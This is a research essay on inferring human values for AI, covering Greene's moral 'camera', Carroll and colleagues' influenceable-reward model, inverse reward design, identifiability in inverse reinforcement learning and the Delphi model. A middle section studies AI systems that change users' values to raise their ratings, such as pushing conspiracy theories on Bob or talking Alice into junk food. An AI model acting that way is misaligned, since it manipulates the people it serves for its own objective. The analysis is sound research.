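In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for the scenes the manufacturer had in mind, while the manual mode is slower but can handle any scene. Automatic moral reactions become reliable through experience, whether our ancestors', our culture's or our own. If none of that experience has prepared us for a problem, Greene argues, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our immediate reaction to be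 a good guide. He concludes that we should rely less on such reactions and more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, and he counts problems created by modern technology among the main examples.

If Greene is right, this is a problem for averaging narrow judgements. Many of these judgements are quick reactions, and people with a similar history tend to have similar ones. Averaging them shows more precisely how that history trained people to respond, but it doesn't correct the errors they share, just as averaging the paths of a thousand turtles would still lead to the street lamps.

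However, deliberate reasoning has to start from some view of what matters, and people get that view from the same history. In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker made a related objection to Greene's earlier work. He argued that to dismiss an intuition because it responds to something morally irrelevant, one first has to judge what is relevant, which neuroscience and evolutionary theory can't settle. Deciding whether a problem is familiar also requires a prior judgement about what is relevant. Wiretapping was a new technology in 1928, but Taft treated it as ordinary listening and Brandeis treated it as an intrusion into private life, both of which were familiar. Whether past experience had prepared people for wiretapping depends on which comparison is right, and Taft and Brandeis disagreed about that.

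This objection seems to defeat the idea that reasoning could replace intuition, but it is less effective against Greene's warning that a first reaction to something new is weak evidence. In the *Causby* judgment, Justice Douglas appealed to intuition when he wrote that "common sense revolts" at letting landowners sue over every flight. But he wrote this twenty years after the Air Commerce Act, when Americans had had plenty of time to get used to aircraft. A judge who had never seen an aircraft might have found it just as obvious that nobody should fly over a stranger's house.

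### Systems that influence the values they learn

A technology can also change people's values by acting on them directly. Micah Carroll and colleagues model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. To the usual states and actions they add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, including their beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the dynamics

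$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

give the probabilities of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state together. The system's action $a_t$ can therefore change the standard by which the person will judge its later actions.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes them. Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of the ratings he gives at each step, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Over ten steps, showing him the theories every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Carroll and colleagues show that this is the best policy whenever there are more than two steps. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly pursue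 this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

An alternative is to score everything by the person's initial reward function, $R_{\theta_0}$. This protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Training a system on a reward model that was learned only once can have the same effect. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's present preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would have come to question.

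Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They point out that our view of who is right can reverse when the same mathematics describes a different story. Bob's numbers could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons and later loves them, and many people would then trust the later judgement. The model may therefore not contain the correct answer. They compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for. Each one either risked influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that, in many settings, the best action was to do nothing. They remain cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

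Averaging over Bob's two cognitive states doesn't help, because −100 and +100 cancel out. Averaging over many users may be worse. Suppose a hundred users are like Bob, and each rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before the system converts them and +100 afterwards. The average rating is −20 when the system has converted 40 of them, and +20 when it has converted 60. If the designer keeps the average up to date, showing conspiracy theories will have a positive rating as soon as the system has converted more than half the users.

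A system whose goal is to give people what they value could change what they value, perhaps to something easier to provide, without changing its goal. So even a system that reliably protects its goals from modification would have some freedom to choose its own target.

Parents, religions and schools have always shaped what people want, but they pull in different directions in different places. A worldwide average therefore removes much of their influence, but only while the world contains many different cultures. Suppose upbringing in a culture shifts its members' judgements by an amount that has a variance of 1 across cultures. With 50 equally large cultures that developed independently, the average has a cultural error with a variance of 0.02. If better communications merged them into four of equal size, the variance would rise to 0.25, however many people took part. An AI system that pushed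 everyone's judgements in the same direction would add a bias that averaging could not remove, however many cultures there were.

This calculation treats culture as a source of error, and many people would reject that. Someone brought up to honour their ancestors probably sees doing so as one of their values, not a distortion of them. But they would still have reason to worry about a system that made cultures more alike, because a later average would give less weight to what they care about.

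### What better facts would repair

Better facts can correct some judgements, such as the old rule about land. Someone who knew why landowners wanted control of the air and how high aircraft fly could have worked out most of the new rule without any new values. Miriam's flu shot is similar, because she only needs to learn that the virus has died out. Once a program had both the facts and the purposes, the remaining disagreement would be about who should pay, like the one between Black and the majority.

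Facts are less help in resolving a disagreement when the concept involved no longer settles the case. Brandeis relied on a factual claim, that much of private life had moved to the telephone, and a judge who didn't know this might well have changed sides on learning it. But two doctors can agree about every measurement of a patient on a ventilator and still disagree about whether the patient is dead. Earlier judgements about death don't settle this, because the people who made them never had to choose between a heartbeat and a working brain. Somebody now has to choose, and their choice will be a new value judgement even if they present it as an interpretation of the old ones.

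When a technology changes people's ends, we could forecast perfectly what they will value after using it for twenty years and still not know whether those later values should count for more than their present ones. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant gradually soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating fast food and being truly satisfied with it. She could know exactly how this happened and still be satisfied, while her earlier self, given the same information, would be horrified. Averaging all her requests would not settle which self's values should count for more, because the number of requests on each side depends partly on how quickly the assistant won her over.

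## Inferring common values from judgements made in different environments

An average of narrow judgements goes wrong in a new environment because it contains people's scores but not the circumstances in which they gave them. One remedy is to record both. A program can then treat each ad hoc value function as evidence about a common reward function, by inferring which rewards would have led someone to write that value function for that environment. Miriam's preference for a flu shot, for example, would be evidence that she dislikes having flu. Once the program has inferred the reward function, it can compute new scores for new dynamics.

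### Reading a reward function in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for engineers who write reward functions for robots. An engineer usually has some situations in mind, writes a reward function, watches what the robot does and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The finished function is a proxy that provides good evidence about what the engineer wants in those situations, but poor evidence about anything else.

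Suppose the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ counts features such as the squares of grass the robot crosses. The engineer's true weights are $w^*$, and the weights they write down for the training environment $\tilde M$ are $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

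The expectation is the true reward that a robot following the proxy would collect in the training environment. The engineer is more likely to write a proxy that produces better behaviour there. $\beta$ measures the engineer's skill. At zero, every proxy is equally likely, and at high values the engineer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training support the same conclusions about $w^*$, even if their numbers are very different.

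The test used small maps made of dirt, grass and a target. The engineer's proxy rewards reaching the target and staying off the grass, but the training map has no lava, so the engineer never thinks about it. Lava then covers 5% of the test map, and a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through it. Because the training map provided no evidence about lava, a robot using the inference considers a range of possible rewards and picks the path with the best worst case. This reliably kept it out of the lava when it had a separate sensor reading for each terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 noisy readings and no label for lava. It still did better than the literal robot, but both robots did much worse if they first sorted the terrain into familiar types, because they could then mistake lava for the target.

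The cautious planning is essential. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward over all the candidates is the same as maximising the reward given by their average weights, which ignores everything the robot has learned about its own uncertainty. The drawback of caution is that the robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava.

### One reward from several environments

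Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan extended the method in 2018 to several environments. Instead of writing one reward function that works everywhere, the designer writes a separate one for each environment, and the program multiplies the likelihoods:

$$P(\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N \mid w^*) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, M_i).$$

This method, called divide and conquer, uses the same inputs as the averaging proposal but can produce a different result, as an invented example shows. A traveller loses 1 point for every minute a trip takes and 4 points for every pound it costs. One designer writes a scoring rule for trips within a city, and another writes one for trips between towns.

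| | Slower option | Faster option | The faster option is better if a pound costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the city | Bus, 60 min, £2 | Taxi, 10 min, £12 | less than 5 points |
| Between towns | Slow train, 90 min, £10 | Fast train, 60 min, £20 | less than 3 points |
| New route | Coach, 100 min, £5 | Express, 20 min, £15 | less than 8 points |

The city designer's rule subtracts 1 point per pound and correctly selects the taxi. The other designer's rule subtracts 20 and correctly selects the slow train. Each rule works where its designer tested it. Their average subtracts 10.5 points per pound and selects the coach on the new route. But the express would be better for the traveller, because it saves 80 minutes, which they value at 80 points, for an extra £10, which they value at only 40.

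The inference uses what the rules select and ignores the particular numbers. Let $c$ be the true cost of a pound in points. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and half of the rules each designer might have written lead to each option, the likelihood is

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c-5}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-c}}.$$

This is 0.53 at $c = 4$ and 0.004 at $c = 10.5$, so the true value is about 130 times as likely as the average. A program that started by treating all non-negative values of $c$ as equally likely would give the express about a 98% probability of being the better choice.

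Now suppose a drone taxi starts flying passengers over people's houses, and the traveller cares about the noise. None of the earlier options involved drones, so the count for this feature was zero on every trip. Its weight therefore drops out of every likelihood, and more judgements about buses and trains wouldn't help to estimate it. The weight also drops out if every option makes the same amount of noise, so the feature has to vary within some environment before choices can reveal its weight. An average would include whatever number the designers wrote for noise, probably zero, and nothing in the average would show that this number was meaningless.

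A program that tracks which weights are uncertain can prompt the designer for information about them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the program proposes new environments to the designer and uses each proxy reward the designer writes as further evidence about the true reward. This could help with drones once somebody has thought of them.

Combining judgements from different environments helps less with mistakes that all designers share, because the likelihood treats their mistakes as unrelated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work.

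### How well people divide the work

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan tested whether people find it easier to write a separate reward for each environment than one reward for all of them. In their first study, participants adjusted the weights of terrain types on grid maps until a simulated robot followed a path that the researchers had marked. They did this both for all the maps at once and for one map at a time. In the second study, 60 people recruited online set four sliders for a robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase and a person's head and torso.

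Working on one environment at a time was faster in both studies, and participants found it easier. In the first study the average rating for ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49. The inferred rewards also had lower regret, which is the true reward a robot loses by following another reward instead of the true one. Applying inverse reward design to the jointly written reward reduced its regret, but the rewards inferred from separate environments still had lower regret.

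The advantage of separate design shrank under some conditions. With five terrain types in total, separate design was clearly better than joint design when each map contained three or four of them. The two were about equal when each map contained two types, which makes the trade-off trivial, or all five, which makes each map as hard as the whole problem. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though separate design had lower regret and was easier in every case. The improvement in regret was not significant when very few rewards would produce the marked path on a given map.

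This is encouraging for narrow judgements, which typically involve only some of the things people care about. But the researchers showed participants the right path and used the same hidden reward for every map. The studies therefore test whether people can supply the evidence when the method's assumptions are true, but not whether those assumptions hold outside the laboratory.

### Evidence that conflicts

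Multiplying likelihoods can give badly wrong answers if an assumption is false. Suppose the two designers had instead written rules that selected the bus in the city and the fast train between towns. The first choice implies that a pound costs more than 5 points, and the second that it costs less than 3. If the program also assumes that the designers are very careful, with $\beta = 1$, it will assign almost all the probability to costs between 3 and 5, even though both designers' choices contradict every value in that range. Values in the range are the most probable only because any other value makes one of the designers' mistakes even larger. They still give the designers' actual choices a probability of only about two in a billion.

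In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that a program should respond to such a conflict by becoming less certain. In their example, someone says they want avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. They may have mentioned toast to impress their friends, or they may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one method of inference gives a confident but wrong answer, and the program can't tell which.

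Their solution combines the behaviour that the two rewards produce. The program draws a random fraction $b$ and simulates a set of paths, with a share $b$ from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second. It then finds a single reward that would explain the mixture, and repeats the process with new fractions to get a spread of candidates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, judged by the true reward, following any of these candidates is at least as good as following the worse of the two original rewards. They also show that no better guarantee is possible, though this one is modest because both original rewards may be bad.

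The method can also miss what the person wants. Suppose one reward gives 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta, and a robot has only enough flour for one dish. If each reward is wrong about the dish it scores highest, the person wants pasta. The method leaves out this possibility because a robot following either reward would not make pasta. The robot therefore starts making dough, which is useful for cake or toast but not for pasta. With a variant that mixes the rewards feature by feature, the possibility is included and the robot leaves the flour alone, but some of what the two rewards agree on is lost. The experiments used one small simulated kitchen, so they illustrate this trade-off but don't show how often it matters.

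### What behaviour can reveal

All these methods produce a range of possible rewards. The reward is identifiable if more evidence would eventually narrow that range to one. Economists met the same problem in the 1970s, when Robert Lucas warned that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can't predict the effects of a new policy. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) cite his critique as a reason to look for people's actual rewards, and examine what prevents those rewards from being identified.

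They assume someone who chooses better actions more often but not always, with a number $\lambda$ measuring how random the choices are. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $T$ the dynamics. Then for any function $v$ that gives each state a value, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s').$$

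Every $v$ fits the behaviour equally well. For example, with 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function has 30 unknown numbers. The three action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free, one for each state. This is the same ambiguity that allows a learned reward to contain hidden information about the dynamics through reward shaping.

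A second environment helps if the person has the same reward in both. Each environment then gives its own expression for $r$, and setting the two equal produces one equation for every state and action, with the two value functions as the unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this fixes the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if

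$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

Here $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $\gamma_i$ is the discount in that environment, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to every reward never changes what anyone does.

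Take someone who is either at home or in a café, and who can stay or set out for the other place. In one town the trip always succeeds. In another, the road is closed half the time. With a discount of 0.9 in both towns the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.55 & -0.45 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 3, as the condition requires. If the trip always succeeded in both towns, the rank would be 2 and the reward would remain ambiguous. The closed road halves the chance of reaching the café but leaves the pleasure or trouble of setting out unchanged, so the change in behaviour separates the two.

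The equations can also have no solution. Cao and colleagues note that two sets of behaviour either identify a common reward or show that none exists. Researchers can therefore test the assumption that people in two environments want the same things, which they cannot do by averaging.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown how quickly a researcher could learn a reward by designing the environments. They assume a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on the state. The researcher first finds the best state by repeatedly pairing up the candidates and letting the agent stay in one or move to the other, which halves the candidates each time. A similar search finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a lottery between the best and the worst, and the researcher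 adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 27 environments. The method can't recover the units of the reward, since a perfectly rational agent behaves the same if every reward doubles. Cao and colleagues can recover them only because they assume they know $\lambda$.

Amin and Singh accept that nobody has that much control over an agent's surroundings, so they also studied a researcher who can only build walls in a maze. They simulated mazes with 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. The best of 1,300 attempts to learn the rewards from a single maze had a maximum error of more than 5.

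### Limits on what more environments can add

In simulations, Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments they tried, and for two grid worlds that differed only in how often the agent slipped. But they prove that it fails, for any number of environments, if the state includes something that changes by itself and that nobody can affect, such as the weather. When people choose to picnic can show that they prefer to do it in the sun, but not how much they would like it to be sunny regardless of what they are doing, because adding a bonus for sunshine to the reward wouldn't change any choice.

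This ambiguity is harmless as long as people can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for such cases. Two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if observing the third would add no new information about the reward. In a grid world, four environments with different winds were enough to find the best policy for any other pattern of wind, although the reward itself remained ambiguous. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, but the inferred reward still led to the best policy in a third environment with much larger shocks to productivity. If a technology let people control the weather, however, the missing bonus for sunshine would matter.

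Narrowing the possible rewards in advance also helps. When the researchers told the program that the company's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, it could identify the reward exactly from two environments. For human values, somebody would first have to list the quantities, and a list drawn up today might omit what matters about a future technology. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward can also be identified if one knows some way of acting that earns an expected reward of zero in every state. It is hard to think of a human activity for which anyone knows this.

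With limited data, a yes-or-no condition can mislead, because two almost identical environments may pass it. In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour therefore proposed measuring how much the environments differ, using the angles between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetectable. They proved that a reward learned from two environments transfers to any dynamics if the two differ enough, and that a reward learned from one environment transfers only to small changes in dynamics. Villin and colleagues, including both of them, have since written a program that chooses which environments to observe. It visits each available environment in turn until its estimate is fairly reliable, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most new information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The upper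 bound on its error shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds, but some error may remain for dynamics outside the available set, however much data it collects.

Other recent theory has mostly extended the limits to new settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the ambiguity remains when states and actions are continuous. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives a similar rank condition for agents who respond to each other. On the practical side, *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) separates the reward for a particular task from a reward that all the tasks share, such as one for behaving sensibly. In its experiments, a variety of tasks was key to learning a meaningful shared reward, and existing methods could imitate an expert well without learning a proper reward.

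### Whether people fit the assumptions

The theorems assume that the program knows the dynamics. When it interprets people's choices, it needs the dynamics they believed in when they chose. A program that used the true effects of leaded petrol to interpret drivers' choices in 1950 would conclude that they valued a smooth engine above their children's health. It could try to infer beliefs and rewards together, but in a world with 10 states and 3 actions, a full description of someone's beliefs about the dynamics has 270 unknown numbers, compared with 30 for the reward. Asking people what they expect to happen is much more practical, but it is only possible while they are alive.

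The reward must also be the same in every environment, which is doubtful if technology changes what people want. In the same small world, two environments with a common reward give 40 numbers to determine 29 unknowns (30 less the constant). If each environment has its own reward, there are 60 unknowns, and each further environment adds 30 unknowns but only 20 numbers. The method then needs an assumption about how much rewards can differ.

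The hardest assumption to justify is that the program has an accurate model of how people make mistakes. The theorems assume that people usually choose what is best for them and that their lapses follow a known pattern. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong assumption about how randomly people choose adds an error proportional to how far their behaviour falls short of the assumed optimum. That error may be tolerable when the lapses are small. But someone who always chooses cake and always regrets it has a consistent bias, and a program that doesn't account for the bias will infer that they prefer cake.

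Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program can't learn people's biases from the same data just by looking for the simplest explanation. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner, a procedure that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ regardless.

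Now let $K$ measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has a fitting pair can produce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, so for some small constant $c$,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

But anyone who has the behaviour can also build some absurd pairs with a few extra lines of code. One pairs a planner that always produces $\pi$ with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. A third pairs a planner that always does the worst possible thing with a reward of −1 for doing whatever the person does. Each absurd pair $(p', R')$ satisfies

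$$K(p', R') \le K(\pi) + c' \le \min_{(p,R)} K(p, R) + c + c',$$

where the minimum is over all pairs that fit. The absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation there is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the sensible pair is probably more complex, because it includes information about which actions are mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

Watching the same person in several environments rules out some of these pairs of planner and reward. If the reward has to be the same function of states and actions everywhere, a reward for "doing whatever the person does" fails once they act differently in the same state in two environments. But more environments can't rule out reversing both the planner and the reward, because someone who maximises $R$ and someone who minimises $-R$ behave identically in every environment. The same problem appears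 when a program learns from several judges and has to work out how far to trust each one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) models a judge's answers as depending only on their trustworthiness multiplied by the difference in reward, so changing the sign of every judge's trustworthiness and every reward would leave the answers the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists also explain their observations with a pair, laws and initial conditions, and one could build absurd pairs there too, for instance by putting the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions. Yet simplicity seems to work well enough in physics. He also doubted that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, since human behaviour is very complicated and the shortest description of it might be in terms of what people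 want and how they fall short. This second criticism is fair, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue for their claim about the sensible pair but don't prove it. It doesn't affect the inequality, though. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, the reversed one is only a few lines longer, so preferring simplicity gives little protection against a system that does the opposite of what people want.

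A more practical reply accepts the theorem and adds assumptions. Armstrong himself concludes that assumptions are needed, and his synthesis of partial preferences begins with one. Almost everybody agrees that people are not perfectly perverse, that regret is usually a sign of a mistake, and that someone who is screaming is probably not enjoying themselves. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases by assuming either that people are nearly rational or that their rewards are known for some of the tasks, with mixed results on simulated agents. The theorem shows that no amount of behaviour can replace such assumptions, but not that the assumptions are wrong. They easily settle the absurd cases but help less with the cake example, since people disagree about whether regret or repeated choice is the better guide to what someone wants.

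### Evidence from history and other cultures

Researchers cannot rearrange a society's technology to learn what its members value, but history has produced many different environments they can compare. Rolland and colleagues point out that their results also apply to a single person whose reward stays fixed while their environment changes over time. Comparing American states that allowed the pill at different times is close to what the rank condition requires, because women in largely the same culture faced different dynamics. This holds at least for the first few years, before the pill had much time to change what people wanted.

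Comparing distant cultures provides more varied dynamics, but their rewards probably vary too. If farmers in one country save more than farmers in another, they may face worse harvests or care more about their grandchildren. One way to separate these explanations is to observe each culture in at least two environments, such as before and after the railway arrived, and infer a separate reward for each culture. A program could then average the rewards. This would make more sense than averaging value functions, because inferring the rewards would already have removed much of the effect of each culture's technology on the scores. The remaining differences would be in what people want, and whether to average those is more a moral question than a statistical one.

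The records fall well short of what the theorems assume. The equations need the probability of every action in every situation, including actions people could have taken but rarely did, while surviving records tend to cover a few kinds of decision by a few kinds of people. Historians also have to reconstruct what those people believed would happen. No one in any society has yet decided whether to copy their own mind or live for 500 years, so the weights that matter only for those decisions have never affected anyone's choices.

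Unlike behaviour, historical records contain people's reasons. A program that could read the Causbys' complaint could learn that they objected to the noise, and not to the mere presence of aircraft above their land, without observing them near a second airport. But it would have to assume that they meant what they said.

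## What models trained on many human judgements show

Language models learn from written text, so they can take in people's reasons as well as their choices. Researchers have also trained them on large collections of narrow judgements, which is the closest thing to a practical test of the proposal. The results bear on whether a model can predict what people would say about a new situation, and whether a system that can predict this will act on it. These are separate questions because someone can know that their neighbours would object to a plan and still carry it out.

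### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. A user types in an action, such as "helping a friend", and the model returns a short verdict, such as "it's good". If the user adds that the friend is spreading fake news, the verdict changes to "it's bad". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues traced the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them.

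The Delphi model was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the people who supplied the judgements as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The source datasets came out in 2020 and 2021, so most of the judgements probably date from around then.

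Nearly nine tenths of the examples come from one dataset, *Social Chemistry 101* (2020). It took its situations from short stories about everyday life, headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one situation, someone pretends to hate pickles so that their partner can have them all. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations.

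The figure of 1.7 million overstates how much people contributed. *Social Chemistry 101* has about 292,000 rules of thumb, which Jiang and colleagues expanded into about 1.5 million examples by adding context, turning statements into questions and reversing them. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", labelled as a statement people disagree with. The extra examples help a model cope with different wordings, but any error in the original judgement carries over to its copies. Asking for repeated judgements has a similar limit. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) describes a subset of 400 rules, each judged by 50 people from a total of only 100.

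Delphi was built on T5, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters, which had already been trained further on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues wanted the model to have this common-sense knowledge because moral judgements often depend on facts. For example, you have to know what electricity does to see why nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

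Crowdworkers judged 92.8% of Delphi's answers correct in a test of 1,000 examples it had not trained on, with three people voting on each answer. GPT-3, a general model from 2020, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its instructions, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. Delphi had trained on the same kind of question, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model understood morality better.

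A version of Delphi trained on a thousandth of the examples scored 86.9% on a separate measure, and training on the full set raised this only to 93.2%. Correlated errors in the judgements could explain such slow gains, but so could T5 having already learned most of the answers from ordinary text. The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on a mixture of bare actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for a set of bare actions seven times as large.

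### Delphi on unfamiliar cases

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Whenever the added context shifted people's judgement, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than a list of verdicts. However, only the combinations were new, since bears and children appear often in ordinary writing.

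The public soon found questions that Delphi handled badly. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children, and okay to spend $15,000 or even $15 million, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. It also reports that users easily provoked racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

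In Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi labels becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Nobody can say whether those answers are right, because people haven't settled what they think about becoming either one. Delphi presents them the same way as its verdicts about bears, with nothing to show that its training data hardly covered the subject. The methods that infer a reward function from several environments would at least have left the relevant weight uncertain.

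Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", made by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi's output conflicted with the declaration for 1.3% of the statements, and for about 6% of those about groups such as the poor and the homeless. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording can be read as a description of how things are, and many poor people do own very little. Delphi had apparently learned both how the world is and how people would like it to be, and the wording determined which one its output reflected.

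The team then paid people to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, many of them about race and gender, and trained an improved version on the results. The two error rates fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. This supports the averaging proposal to some extent, because more narrow judgements filled the gaps. But the researchers found the gaps through the millions of questions people had asked the public version, and the people correcting the answers already had views about race and gender. For a technology that people haven't encountered, researchers would have neither such questions to guide them nor correctors with existing views.

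Delphi could go wrong on questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The researchers also tried to correct such errors with rules instead of more data. Their hybrid system splits a sentence into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, adds verdicts based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, and looks for the largest consistent set. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult questions from the public but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The researchers had to choose the principles, which brought back some of the discretion that learning from examples was supposed to remove.

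### What agreement with people measures

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that averaging moral judgements to find the right answer is a category error. They recall a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. An ox has a weight that can be checked, but they argue that morality has no such answer. At best, a model like Delphi reproduces the opinions of the people who supplied its data. Those opinions often favour the status quo, as in parts of Europe where a majority is hostile to Roma people.

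The claim about category error depends on whether averaging is supposed to estimate values or construct them, which is disputed. But the point about the status quo would hold even if moral questions had answers as definite as an ox's weight. If the ox had drunk forty litres of water just before the contest and nobody in the crowd knew, the average guess would be about forty kilograms too low.

Talat and colleagues also criticize the Norm Bank for mixing moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice. Like the preference for a flu shot, this verdict could go out of date, for instance if someone invented a cure for soy allergy, but its wording doesn't show that it depends on medical facts.

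Critics' most general objection is that societies revise their ethics through argument, which a fixed average can't replace. Nineteenth-century defences of slavery had wide support in the United States, and people changed their minds partly because a minority kept disagreeing. The Norm Bank records disagreement poorly. A model that gives everyone the same verdict has to discard most of that disagreement, and it leaves people who think the verdict is wrong with nobody to argue with.

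Jiang and colleagues later accepted much of this. They warn that a model trained on crowd judgements will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices, and they say Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on what people should do. Rawls later argued that general principles of justice and common opinion should each correct the other. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what to do next. Jiang and colleagues would combine crowd judgements with principles and gather them from more cultures, while Talat and colleagues would rather build specific safety measures into machines, as engineers do with seat belts, than have machines make moral judgements.

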